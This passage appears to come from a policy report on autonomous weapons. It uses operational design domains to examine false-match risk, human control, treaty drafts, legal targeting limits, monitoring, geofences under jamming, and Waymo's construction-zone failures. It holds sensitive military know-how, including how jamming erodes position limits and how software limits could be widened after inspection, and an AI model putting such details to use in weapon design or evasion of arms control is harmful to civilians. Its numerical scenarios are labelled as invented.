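| Civilian presence | A false match for 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, in traffic of up to 10 vehicles per square kilometre | About 112 civilian vehicles expected during the search, and no village in the square |
| Number of attacks | One per munition, with up to four munitions at once | One munition |
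| Communications | Satellite navigation throughout, and a link to the operator until the final dive | The same |
| On leaving any of these conditions | Break off and fly to a disposal point | An empty quarry two kilometres to the west |

Several of these entries depend on each other. Without satellite navigation, for example, the munition can't reliably stay in its area or find the quarry. The last row is useful only if the weapon can detect that it has left its domain.

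The table has no column for the law because it can't be reduced to a setting entered before launch. The commander still has to judge whether destroying one howitzer is worth the expected risk to the people in 112 vehicles.

### How many vehicles will the weapon see?

A false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 is less reassuring than it sounds, because the munition will scan many vehicles. Suppose the commander's first plan was to search a square measuring five kilometres on each side for 30 minutes. The square initially contains four civilian vehicles per square kilometre, or 100 in all. Another enters across each kilometre of the boundary every four minutes. The boundary is 20 kilometres long, so five enter every minute, or 150 in half an hour.

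In the worst case, the munition scans all 250. The chance that it correctly passes over every one is 0.999 to the power of 250, or about 78 per cent, which leaves about a 22 per cent chance of at least one false match.

The commander can reduce this by tightening the area, the time or both:

| Area and time | Vehicles at the start | Vehicles that arrive | Total | Chance of at least one false match |
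|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km², 30 minutes | 100 | 150 | 250 | 22% |
| 16 km², 30 minutes | 64 | 120 | 184 | 17% |
| 25 km², 12 minutes | 100 | 60 | 160 | 15% |
| 16 km², 12 minutes | 64 | 48 | 112 | 11% |

The tighter plan halves the risk, which a shorter search alone could not have done in practice. Even if the munition scanned all 25 square kilometres in an instant, it would detect the 100 vehicles already there, and the risk would be about 10 per cent.

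Tighter bounds also reduce the chance of finding the howitzer, though perhaps not by much. At 40 metres per second, with a camera that covers a strip 600 metres wide, the munition needs about 11 minutes to cover 16 square kilometres once, ignoring turns, so 12 minutes is just enough.

A false match does not always kill someone. The munition may find the howitzer first and end its search, or the operator may abort the attack. If the munition does strike the misidentified vehicle, the number of deaths depends on how many people are inside, since it could be an empty lorry or a full bus.

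The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, so that each vehicle carries the same 1 in 1,000 risk whatever happened with the others. Real mistakes tend to cluster. If mobile cranes cause almost all of them, the average rate from the tests would overstate the risk of a false match on a road without cranes, where there is almost none, and understate it in a depot with 20 cranes, where a false match is almost certain.

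The false-match rate may be wrong for that afternoon. If haze or an unfamiliar local make of lorry raised it to 1 in 200, the 22 per cent chance would rise to 71 per cent. The risk also grows with the number of munitions, so a limit that seems cautious for one may be far too loose for a whole operation. Ten munitions searching ten separate squares under the tighter plan would scan 1,120 vehicles in total, with a 67 per cent chance of at least one false match.

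These figures are invented, and a real staff would have poorer data on traffic than on the weapon. The calculation is still worth doing because someone has to write down the number of vehicles and the error rate. It also shows that the time and area limits are meant to control how many opportunities the weapon has to make an error.

### How much human control does each setting need?

An ODD sets out where a weapon works and can help decide how closely a person must supervise it there. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard of control for all weapons. No single standard could be strict enough for a drone over a city and still allow ship defences that have to react in seconds.

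They propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part covers what the weapon's mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. The "then" part sets the control required. By default, a human chooses each target, with or without suggestions from a computer. States could agree on exceptions:

- A program may select the target, subject to human approval, if planners have already identified and located it. The same applies to targets that turn up during a mission, provided that a human confirms that no civilians or civilian objects are there.
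- A program may select and attack under a human veto when it defends a site or vehicle with people in it. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, is one example.
- Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so they always count in favour of more human control.
- No exception allows a weapon to select and attack targets without any human involvement after activation.

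The invented munition fails this test because it loiters, searches for targets that nobody has located, and operates in an area with civilian vehicles. Under the default rule, a human would have to choose each target, even if the exposure were halved.

A rough calculation supports their caution. Suppose an operator had to approve each attack and caught nine in ten false matches. Under the first plan, the chance of attacking at least one false match would drop from 22 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, a much bigger improvement than the tighter bounds achieved. The nine-in-ten rate is a guess, and a tired operator who trusts the machine would do worse. But even an operator who caught only half would cut the risk to about 12 per cent, nearly as low as under the tighter plan.

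One objection to the veto exception is that defending people doesn't by itself make a veto adequate. Patriot was also defending people when it shot down an American jet in automatic mode. The "where" part would have to cover friendly air traffic too, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's examples mostly concern civilians.

Governments have adopted the idea that human control should vary with the setting, at least in their wording. The Australian Army's website The Cove quotes British military doctrine on human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", and the Geneva draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither phrase helps an officer much until someone specifies the contexts, and the rows of an ODD are one way to specify them.

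### Limits in existing texts

Boulanin and colleagues have already proposed bounding a weapon by time, area and target type. They put these limits first among their three kinds of control, alongside control of the environment and human supervision. They say the limits are needed because something in the surroundings triggers the attack, so the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where.

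In May 2021 the ICRC turned similar ideas into recommendations to governments. It proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and on any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the targets, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which they are used, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians.

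The American directive and the Geneva draft contain comparable limits:

| Text | Time and area | Target type | Number of attacks | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and colleagues | Limits on both | Limits on type and task | Limits on the weapon's effects | Deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms |
| ICRC, 2021 | Limits on both | Only objects that are military by nature, for example, and never people | Limits on scale | Human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation |
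| Department of Defense, 2023 | Must match what commanders and operators intend | A substantial change brings a new senior review | No specific limit | End the attack or get more operator input |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Limits on both, within a defined perimeter | Limits on type, and only military objects | Limits on attacks without human input | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |

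The American directive comes closest to an ODD because its approvals are, in effect, valid only for a set of conditions. If developers modify an approved autonomous weapon so that its algorithms, its intended environments, targets or missions, or the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from what officials reviewed, the weapon normally needs senior approval again, both before development and before fielding. The directive exempts mines, even though they need a time limit more than most weapons do. The department was due to update the directive by early September 2026, so these details may have changed.

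Under the Geneva draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, which fits the split between ODD and mission bounds. The draft also bans the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Its more detailed limits are weaker because they are worded as measures states "should" apply.

The expert group has since replaced that draft with a final version, which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the group's chair said that the final text still specifies how humans should exercise control. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought late changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone.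 The December wording is therefore a guide to what governments have discussed, but it may not match what they accepted.

The states also disagree about what they accepted. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon.

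In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the group works, met to decide what should follow. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The experts will instead go on drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). Two days before that decision, the ICRC warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

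An ODD would add a requirement for evidence to these texts. A state could comply with a requirement to "limit duration" by choosing 30 minutes, or 30 days, without explaining why. With an ODD, it would have to show that the weapon works for that long, in that terrain and against those targets, with all the conditions combined. The commander would then start from test results when setting limits. The rule that excludes unlisted conditions would also help, because none of the texts in the table specifies what happens in unforeseen conditions.

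Boulanin and colleagues give a reason for caution when they recommend that new rules focus on human obligations and responsibilities rather than technological fixes, partly because technology changes quickly. A detailed ODD could encourage officers to treat an attack as lawful because every condition in the table is met. The best protection is to keep the three kinds of limit separate, so that nobody mistakes the designer's evidence for the commander's legal judgement.

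Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Armed forces will not want to publish a specification that gives the visibility at which a weapon starts to misread targets, because an enemy could use it to decide when to move its howitzers. The Geneva draft already allows states to withhold information about their legal reviews for national security reasons. A treaty could require every state to write an ODD for each autonomous weapon without disclosing it, but other governments would then have to take its contents on trust.

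## Can the laws of war be written as operating conditions?

Engineers must be able to specify each condition in an operational design domain (ODD), and a sensor must be able to check it. Rain, darkness and distance from a boundary meet these requirements, but "lawful targets only" does not, because whether a target is lawful can depend on facts a sensor cannot detect, such as who is using a lorry today.

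*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to build moral rules into machines, describes a technique in which programmers list states that must never occur and the software checks each action against the list before taking it. If the software can satisfy a constraint, the forbidden state is mathematically certain never to arise. One constraint could forbid strikes within 500 metres of a hospital's coordinates, but it may not protect the hospital if someone has entered those coordinates wrongly. The survey considers distinction and proportionality fundamentally difficult to turn into constraints.

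### From a radar to a wounded soldier

An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. It can contribute by its nature, as a tank does, or by its location, as a hill might. A hotel can contribute by its use, while troops sleep there, and a bridge by its purpose, if enemy forces are about to cross it.

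The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that people who activate an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. They can do this only if a target's legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. An ODD therefore has to account for how long that status lasts as well as whether a sensor can detect it.

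| Possible target | What a sensor can register | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Military radar that is transmitting | Frequency, pulse pattern and direction | Whose radar it is, and what stands beside it |
| Warship at sea | Sound, outline, speed and course | Which navy it belongs to, and whether it has surrendered |
| Tank | Shape, heat and movement | Which side is using it, and whether it can still fight |
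| Lorry carrying troops | Shape, size and route | Whether soldiers are using it, and for how long |
| Fighter | A human outline, perhaps a rifle or uniform | Whether the law allows an attack on this person |
| Fighter who is surrendering or wounded | Raised arms, a dropped weapon, a body lying still | What the person intends and can still do |

A military radar is the easiest case because it has to transmit to work, and few civilian objects emit similar signals. But the signal does not show whose radar it is. In March 2003 an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at an American Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

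The same problem arises at sea. As the ICRC notes, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a particular type of military submarine. However, Greece and Turkey both operate German-designed Type 209 submarines, so a target profile for that type might not distinguish one navy's submarines from the other's. A commander can solve this by setting mission bounds that confine the weapon to waters where no friendly or neutral submarine of that type is sailing. The commander then makes that judgement before launch, and the weapon only has to stay inside the area.

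Tanks need more care because both armies in Ukraine use T-72s, and a wreck can have much the same outline as a working tank. Destroying the wreck would bring no advantage. But a tank's status usually changes slowly enough for a commander to judge it before launch.

A civilian lorry that soldiers have requisitioned is a much harder case. Suppose a district has 50 lorries of one model on its roads and the enemy has requisitioned five of them. If a weapon recognises the model perfectly, is equally likely to find any of the 50 first, and attacks the first one it finds, it has a 90 per cent chance of hitting a civilian lorry. Better recognition would not reduce that figure, because all 50 match the profile.

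The status of such a vehicle can also expire. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. A time limit on the weapon's search helps only if it is shorter than the military use. If the bus carries soldiers for 20 minutes, a weapon with a half-hour limit could stay within that limit and still hit the bus when it is carrying only civilians.

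Even a perfect view of a person may not show whether the law allows an attack. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. The law still forbids attacking the thief if the motive is personal gain. But stealing the weapons to help the other side counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, and the thief loses protection from attack while doing so. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. A rifle and a uniform aren't enough to show that someone may be attacked either, since military medics may carry light weapons for self-defence without losing their protection.

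Surrender can take seconds, and there is no agreed way to do it. Some states, including the United States and Canada, regard a white flag as a request to negotiate, while others, including France and Belgium, accept it as surrender. A soldier putting down a rifle may briefly move much like one about to raise it. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, thrash in pain or crawl towards the enemy for medical help.

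Researchers disagree about how far software could learn to recognise these signs. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) rates the task as anything from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". It demonstrates a standard image-recognition algorithm that finds the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This is an easy case, because the emblem is meant to be seen from a distance. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most people the law protects carry no emblem, so a weapon would have to infer their condition from images.

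The 2021 paper also lists beacons among the possible signs of surrender. A beacon would let a sensor check for surrender, provided enemies didn't abuse it. But it would help only soldiers who had one and could reach it, whereas the law protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones without beacons, but in those cases a person was watching through the camera and could work out what they meant.

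### Proportionality after launch

A weapon's sensors can measure only part of the civilian harm that a commander must weigh against military advantage. A camera can count the people standing near a howitzer, but not those indoors. The advantage of destroying the howitzer depends on plans at headquarters, which the sensors cannot detect.

Suppose a brigade plans to cross a river at three o'clock, and one howitzer covers the crossing. At two, the commander launches a loitering munition at the howitzer, having judged that the advantage of destroying it justifies some risk to a family in a nearby farmhouse. At twenty past two, the brigade cancels the crossing. The munition's sensors detect no change because the howitzer and the family are still in place, but the expected harm to the family may now be excessive relative to the advantage of destroying the howitzer.

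The cancellation does not make the launch unlawful, because the test is what the commander could reasonably expect at the time. But the duty to take precautions still applies after launch, and a commander with a working link can call off the strike if it would now be disproportionate. The ICRC's position is that users of a weapon without a link must allow beforehand for all reasonably foreseeable changes. Armies often cancel river crossings, so this commander might have to ask before launch whether the strike would still be justified if the crossing were cancelled.

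Using several munitions complicates the comparison. If 12 radars guard a coast and an air force needs a gap between them, the first few strikes are valuable because they open the gap. After that, destroying another radar may add little, even though its signal is like the others'. The ICRC accepts that planners may assess each strike in light of a larger attack on an air-defence system if the strikes belong together. Otherwise, they must weigh each strike's advantage separately. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, emphasise the advantage of an attack "as a whole", which allows dispute about where one attack ends.

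A commander can turn the judgement into a number for a single mission, for example by setting the munition to break off if its camera detects more than two people within 50 metres of the target. The weapon can apply that limit but can't assess whether it is still right. The limit goes out of date when the military situation changes, which is another reason to keep searches short.

### Conditions stricter than the law

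Engineers can't copy these legal rules into an ODD, but they can write conditions that are stricter than the law. For example, an ODD can exclude all lorries, even though the law allows an attack on a lorry while it carries troops. It can also require an area with no civilians in it, which is stricter than the legal rule that tolerates some incidental harm to them. The drawback is that these conditions also rule out some lawful attacks.

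The ICRC's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature works in this way. According to its working paper, the December 2025 draft of the Geneva text contained that restriction, but the draft report of July 2026 did not. Dropping the restriction left each commander to decide when an autonomous weapon could lawfully attack a borrowed lorry, a judgement the restriction would have made unnecessary. The change did not make such attacks lawful in general.

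Strict operating conditions do not fulfil all of a commander's duties either. In the ICRC's view, a technical safeguard such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. If another available weapon would let a person step in and spare civilians, the commander may have to use that weapon instead.

States would also write different conditions from the same law. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports that many disagreements about autonomous weapons come from older disagreements about the law of war. The compendium, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lets officials start from a fictional battle and work backwards to technical requirements, such as how precise a geofence must be. They can then change the civilian presence or the quality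 of the intelligence and see whether their answer still holds. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, the compendium contains 43 scenarios and gives no answers. Two governments could therefore work through the same scenario and reach different ODDs, though they would find out where they disagree.

### The "moral ODD"

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues at Delft University of Technology (2021) argue in *Meaningful human control* that an ODD should cover what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. They call this a "moral operational design domain", or moral ODD. Their simplest example is a hammer, which people can use as a weapon but ought to use for nails.

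Designers would first describe the physical setting and how people and the machine interact. They would then use interviews, workshops and past cases to find out which moral reasons matter to the people involved. For a car, these might include safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people, and they may conflict.

The designers must also keep the system inside the domain. They can enforce physical limits with a geofence, or with controls like those on aircraft that block commands to fly beyond safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest statistical guarantees about outcomes but warn that these may not hold in real use. They admit that the boundaries of a moral ODD "will remain blurred", because morally relevant factors are hard to measure and people disagree about them. They conclude that humans should decide whether a system may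 ever go outside those boundaries, and may also decide not to use AI in some settings.

Their two worked cases are a supervised self-driving car and software that scores job applicants' video interviews. Neither is a weapon, although the phrase "meaningful human control" came from the weapons debate. The distinction between "can" and "ought" suits weapons well, because a munition may be able to recognise a lorry that it ought not to attack.

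The method is harder to apply to weapons. An employer who doubts a score can interview the applicant again, but a munition about to strike may have no link to anyone who could resolve a doubt. Designers also have to rely on the law of war to protect the interests of civilians on the enemy's side, who are among the people with the most at stake but will not take part in the design workshops.

Letting people go outside the boundary is also riskier in war. A hiring manager may use that freedom to reconsider a good applicant whom the software rejected, but a commander under fire would more often be tempted to attack something the designers had excluded. For weapons, it would be safer to treat unclear cases as outside the domain.

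### When harm is the function

In the hammer example, injuring someone is misuse. A weapon is meant to destroy things and often to kill people, which changes what counts as an error.

When a car injures someone, something has gone wrong, even if the car was not at fault. Engineers can therefore aim for zero injuries and compare cars by injuries per mile. Users of an autonomous weapon want it to harm the right targets, so they count both a wrong attack and a missed one as errors. If the weapon harmed nobody for a year, it might have correctly held fire, or it might have failed to find any targets.

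A car can also err in two directions, by braking for a plastic bag or by failing to brake for a child. Its designers judge both errors by whether people get hurt. A needless stop usually does much less harm, so they can choose which error to risk more easily than weapon designers can.

Suppose that a weapon on its strict setting finds and destroys 60 of 100 enemy rocket launchers and attacks one civilian lorry by mistake. On a looser setting, it finds and destroys 90 launchers and attacks five lorries. If each surviving launcher kills 0.2 people on average, the looser setting saves six lives by destroying 30 more launchers. If each lorry carries 1.5 people on average and all of them die, the four extra mistaken attacks kill six people.

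The totals are equal, but the law does not allow the commander simply to add them up. The six people saved might be the commander's own soldiers, while those in the lorries are civilians, whom the commander must take feasible precautions to spare. Listing both error rates in an ODD does not determine which setting is acceptable.

People also disagree about whether a missed attack is an error. Almost everyone on a road benefits when cars make fewer mistakes, but a rocket launcher's crew benefits when a weapon misses it. A treaty negotiator may therefore count only wrong attacks, while an officer counts missed ones too. They could then disagree about whether the same test results show that the weapon has improved.

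### Should the domain exclude people as targets?

The ICRC's legal argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people rests on the duty to judge every possible strike in advance. A person's status can change within seconds, and the signs of that change depend on context. A general target profile is unlikely to cover them all, so the user can't be confident that every strike will be lawful. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations, though it doesn't say that lawful use is impossible.

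Large numbers make the problem worse. Suppose a swarm finds 200 soldiers, 40 of them wounded or surrendering, and its software spares nine in ten of the 40. It still attacks four people whom the law protects. If the software could not recognise surrender or wounds at all, the swarm would attack all 40. The ICRC argues that using such weapons on a large scale could violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

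The ICRC also points to earlier treaties that protect people more strictly than objects, such as the 1997 mine-ban treaty, which outlaws anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. That precedent has weakened because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The ICRC also worries that police forces or criminals might acquire weapons that seek out and attack people, a concern that would remain even if the weapons were accurate on the battlefield.

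The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. The ICRC (2026) describes the ethical problem as "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over humans because they have no morality and cannot themselves die. On this view, a machine should not kill someone just because sensor readings matched a pattern, without a human having considered whether to kill that person.

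Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, also argues that designers can reduce bias in autonomous weapons but cannot eliminate it, so groups that already face discrimination would suffer a disproportionate share of the deaths.

The dignity argument seems to rule out more weapons than the ICRC proposes to ban. The ban would cover weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or that use a target profile representing a person. A weapon that targets T-72s would remain legal, although a T-72 has a crew of three and no human would have chosen to attack those particular people. The legal argument supports treating tanks differently from people, because a tank's legal status is fairly stable. The distinction is harder to justify on dignity grounds, unless it matters morally that the weapon was aiming at the vehicle rather than the crew.

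David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues against new restrictions in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, saying that these weapons could harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. Software does not get tired, frightened or vengeful, and an uncrewed aircraft can circle for longer before anyone has to decide. Greater accuracy allows smaller warheads, or none. When Deptula commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, Iraqi units placed air-defence weapons close to legally protected sites, so he ordered attacks with inert bombs, which can destroy a target by impact without exploding.

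That is good evidence for precision but not for autonomy, because people chose those targets. The targets were also weapons, whose status was much clearer than a person's. Deptula goes further and says that autonomous weapons are by definition not indiscriminate because they "can select targets", but by that reasoning even a contact mine would not be indiscriminate.

Deptula is more persuasive about what an army would do without such weapons. Suppose enemy soldiers hold a trench near a village, and jamming rules out a remotely operated drone. Without an autonomous munition, the commander may fire a barrage of unguided shells instead. Shells can't recognise surrender either, and some may land in the village. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask users of their scenarios to make this kind of comparison by considering whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a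 non-autonomous one.

The ICRC would answer that a commander who orders a barrage chooses the place and the moment, and can judge who is likely to be there. But that difference shrinks as the mission bounds tighten. If an autonomous munition may attack only in one trench, for the next two minutes, its commander has nearly the same judgement to make as one who orders a barrage. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that, for military systems in general, context and limits on use usually matter far more than the system itself in deciding whether its use is permissible.

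The trench example shows that a complete ban would probably rule out some attacks that are lawful and less harmful than the alternatives. But the example depends on tight bounds, a nearby village and no usable operator link, and commanders in a hurry might stretch an exception to cover cases without these conditions. Engineers can also put "no people as targets" in an ODD, but they can't do the same with "only soldiers who are still fighting", at least until software can recognise surrender and wounds far more reliably than anyone has yet shown.

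## How can anyone know that a weapon works inside its domain and stops at the edge?

An operational design domain (ODD) protects people only if the weapon works properly inside it and stops operating outside it. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for car makers from the University of York, calls for proof that a vehicle drives safely while the defined conditions hold, and that it detects when they no longer hold and then reaches a safe state.

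Proving that a weapon stops at the edge of its ODD can matter as much as proving that it works inside, even if ODD exits are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army launches 10,000 loitering munitions and 500 of them meet conditions outside their ODD. Of those, 450 detect this and break off. Inside the ODD, one flight in 1,000 ends in an attack on the wrong target, so the other 9,500 flights produce nine or ten wrong attacks. If the 50 munitions that missed the exit attack the wrong target one time in five, they add ten more. Those 50 flights, 0.5 per cent of the total, would then cause about half of the wrong attacks, and improving the weapon's performance inside the ODD would not prevent the ones they cause.

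### Measuring an edge and inferring one

Checking whether a system is still inside its ODD is called ODD monitoring. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts the check into logic. In Shakeri's example, a car is inside its ODD if and only if its current sensor readings make all three of these statements true:

(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

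A computer can evaluate that line thousands of times a second. Supplying the values is harder. A car has an instrument for speed, but software has to infer "pedestrian present = false" from images. If the software overlooks a pedestrian, the monitor will wrongly count that condition as met.

| Condition | How a weapon could check it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Clock | Very little |
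| Speed and height | Instruments | Small errors of a known size |
| Position | Satellite signals or motion sensors | Jamming, or errors that grow during the flight |
| Construction site | Recognising cones, signs and machinery | An unfamiliar layout looks like an ordinary road |
| Crowd | Counting people in an image | Trees and roofs hide people |

Engineers can allow for an instrument's error by adding a margin, such as stopping at a reading of 55 km/h when the limit is 60. No such margin exists for the error of mistaking a crowd for a hedge. The monitor may also use the same camera as the target-recognition software, in which case anything that obscures the camera's view impairs both.

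Some conditions have no sensor. Shakeri, for example, mentions cars that cannot detect smoke. A specification that excludes everything unlisted doesn't solve this problem, because a weapon can't stay within a limit on something it can't sense. Somebody has to check those conditions before launch.

When part of the system fails, a car can restrict its ODD while driving, an idea Shakeri credits to a 2018 proposal by Colwell and colleagues. A car that loses a sensor might limit itself to slow roads in daylight instead of stopping at once. A munition with a failing heat sensor might likewise accept only targets that its camera can see at close range.

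*Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 people who work on automated driving, mostly at car makers and their suppliers. Most of them wanted engineers to describe a zone just beyond the ODD, where the system performs worse but is still safe. In a similar zone for a weapon, the munition could keep flying and searching but not attack. The interviewees also said that developers don't always label their assumptions as assumptions. For example, a team may train its software on dry roads without recording that as a limit, and a monitor then can't check for it.

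### Waymo and the closed freeway

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, spent much of 2026 trying to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account. Six times in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

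Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The new version recognised work zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it handled planned roadworks and gave its remote staff more ways to help. By 29 June, every car that could drive without a human had the update.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 the next day, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars posed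 "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Waymo said that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused its freeway rides in other states.

A failure rate can't be calculated from these incidents because nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly. In some incidents the car failed to recognise the construction zone, which better cameras would help with. In others it gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, and better cameras wouldn't help with that.

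An earlier recall shows the second kind of failure more clearly. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. A weapon would fail in the same way if it detected a probable crowd, changed its angle slightly and attacked anyway.

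As a stopgap, Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. The depth of water ahead is hard to infer, but a car can check its position on a map and receive a weather warning. Location and weather are crude substitutes for depth, because restrictions based on them keep cars off many dry roads and would not prevent them from entering a street flooded by a burst water main on a sunny day.

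California's freeway ban works in much the same way. A car may not recognise a work zone, but its map shows which roads are freeways. The ban also keeps the car off the great majority of freeway stretches, which have no roadworks. The DMV will lift it only when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

A weapon designer could make the same trade. Instead of relying on software to recognise a column of refugees, the designer could exclude every main road, and a strip on either side, from the ODD. The munition could not attack howitzers near a road, but it would need only its position to apply the rule.

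### What is a geofence worth without satellites?

A geofence is a boundary stored as coordinates, which the software compares with the vehicle's position. California's new rules for driverless cars use geofences in emergencies. If a building is on fire, local officials can declare an area closed, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of getting the message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A geofence sent this way needs a radio link and a reliable position, and jamming can deprive a weapon of both.

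The imaginary munition in the earlier specification kept its aim points 200 metres inside the boundary, allowing 150 metres for errors in its position and 50 for fragments. If jamming blocks the satellite signals, the munition can still estimate its position from its own accelerations and turns, but small errors add up. If the position error starts at 10 metres and grows by 20 metres a minute, it reaches 150 metres after seven minutes. After that, the munition can no longer reliably determine whether its target is inside the boundary, which in effect limits the search to seven minutes instead of the planned 12.

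The specification was stricter, requiring the munition to break off as soon as it lost satellite navigation. The seven minutes are still useful because the munition then has to find the quarry where it is meant to crash. At 40 metres per second, it could reach the quarry from the far side of the search area in two and a half minutes, by which time the error would have grown to about 60 metres. If it kept searching for the full seven minutes, it might no longer be able to find the quarry.

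Cameras can help by matching the ground below to stored images, as the Tomahawk does, but the weapon is then inferring its position. Fresh snow or a month of shelling may change the landscape, and open water has no features to match. False satellite signals, a form of deliberate deception, are worse than no signals because the weapon keeps navigating by a wrong position.

A clock keeps working when a weapon loses satellite signals, so it can still enforce a time limit. Carrying only enough fuel for a short flight also works without signals, and it caps how far any navigation error can take the weapon. For a weapon that may lose satellite signals, a commander should therefore rely more on a short time limit than on an exact boundary.

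### Who can widen the domain?

Waymo could narrow its ODD within a day because the limits were in its software. Software can widen an ODD just as quickly, so California requires taxi companies to get regulators' approval for an expansion. The DMV approved a larger area for Waymo in northern California on 21 November 2025, according to a map the company filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). When Waymo expanded again, it also had to update its passenger safety plan, which the commission approved in August 2026 (CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026)).

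A weapon's limits might be stored in a file that a technician can edit in the field. A crew under pressure could delete the line "no attacks in snow", and the weapon would then fly under a certificate that was issued with that limit in place.

A digital signature can enforce the rule that commanders may narrow an ODD but not widen it. The weapon will not launch unless the testing authority has signed its domain file, and the commander enters any tighter limits separately, as mission bounds. The weapon should also record which file it used. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a 2021 study for the US Navy by Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, recommends keeping similar records from each operation and from the period before a system reaches the fleet.

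These safeguards work against a hurried crew, but not against a government, which holds the signing key and can sign any software it likes. This complicates arms control, because an inspector could confirm that a munition's software limited it to 12 minutes and to vehicles, and an update could remove both limits the next day. Physical limits are easier to trust, because a software update can't extend the range of a munition whose battery lasts only 15 minutes.

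### What went wrong when cars met the real world

Proving that a system works inside its domain is a separate problem, and there is far more evidence on it for cars than for weapons. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, uses that evidence in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026), where she sorts the 2023 crashes of self-driving cars in California into four categories. The right-hand column below adds a possible military counterpart to each.

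| Category | Share of crashes | Example on the road | Possible counterpart in a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and the car behind hits it | The weapon attacks a crane as a howitzer |
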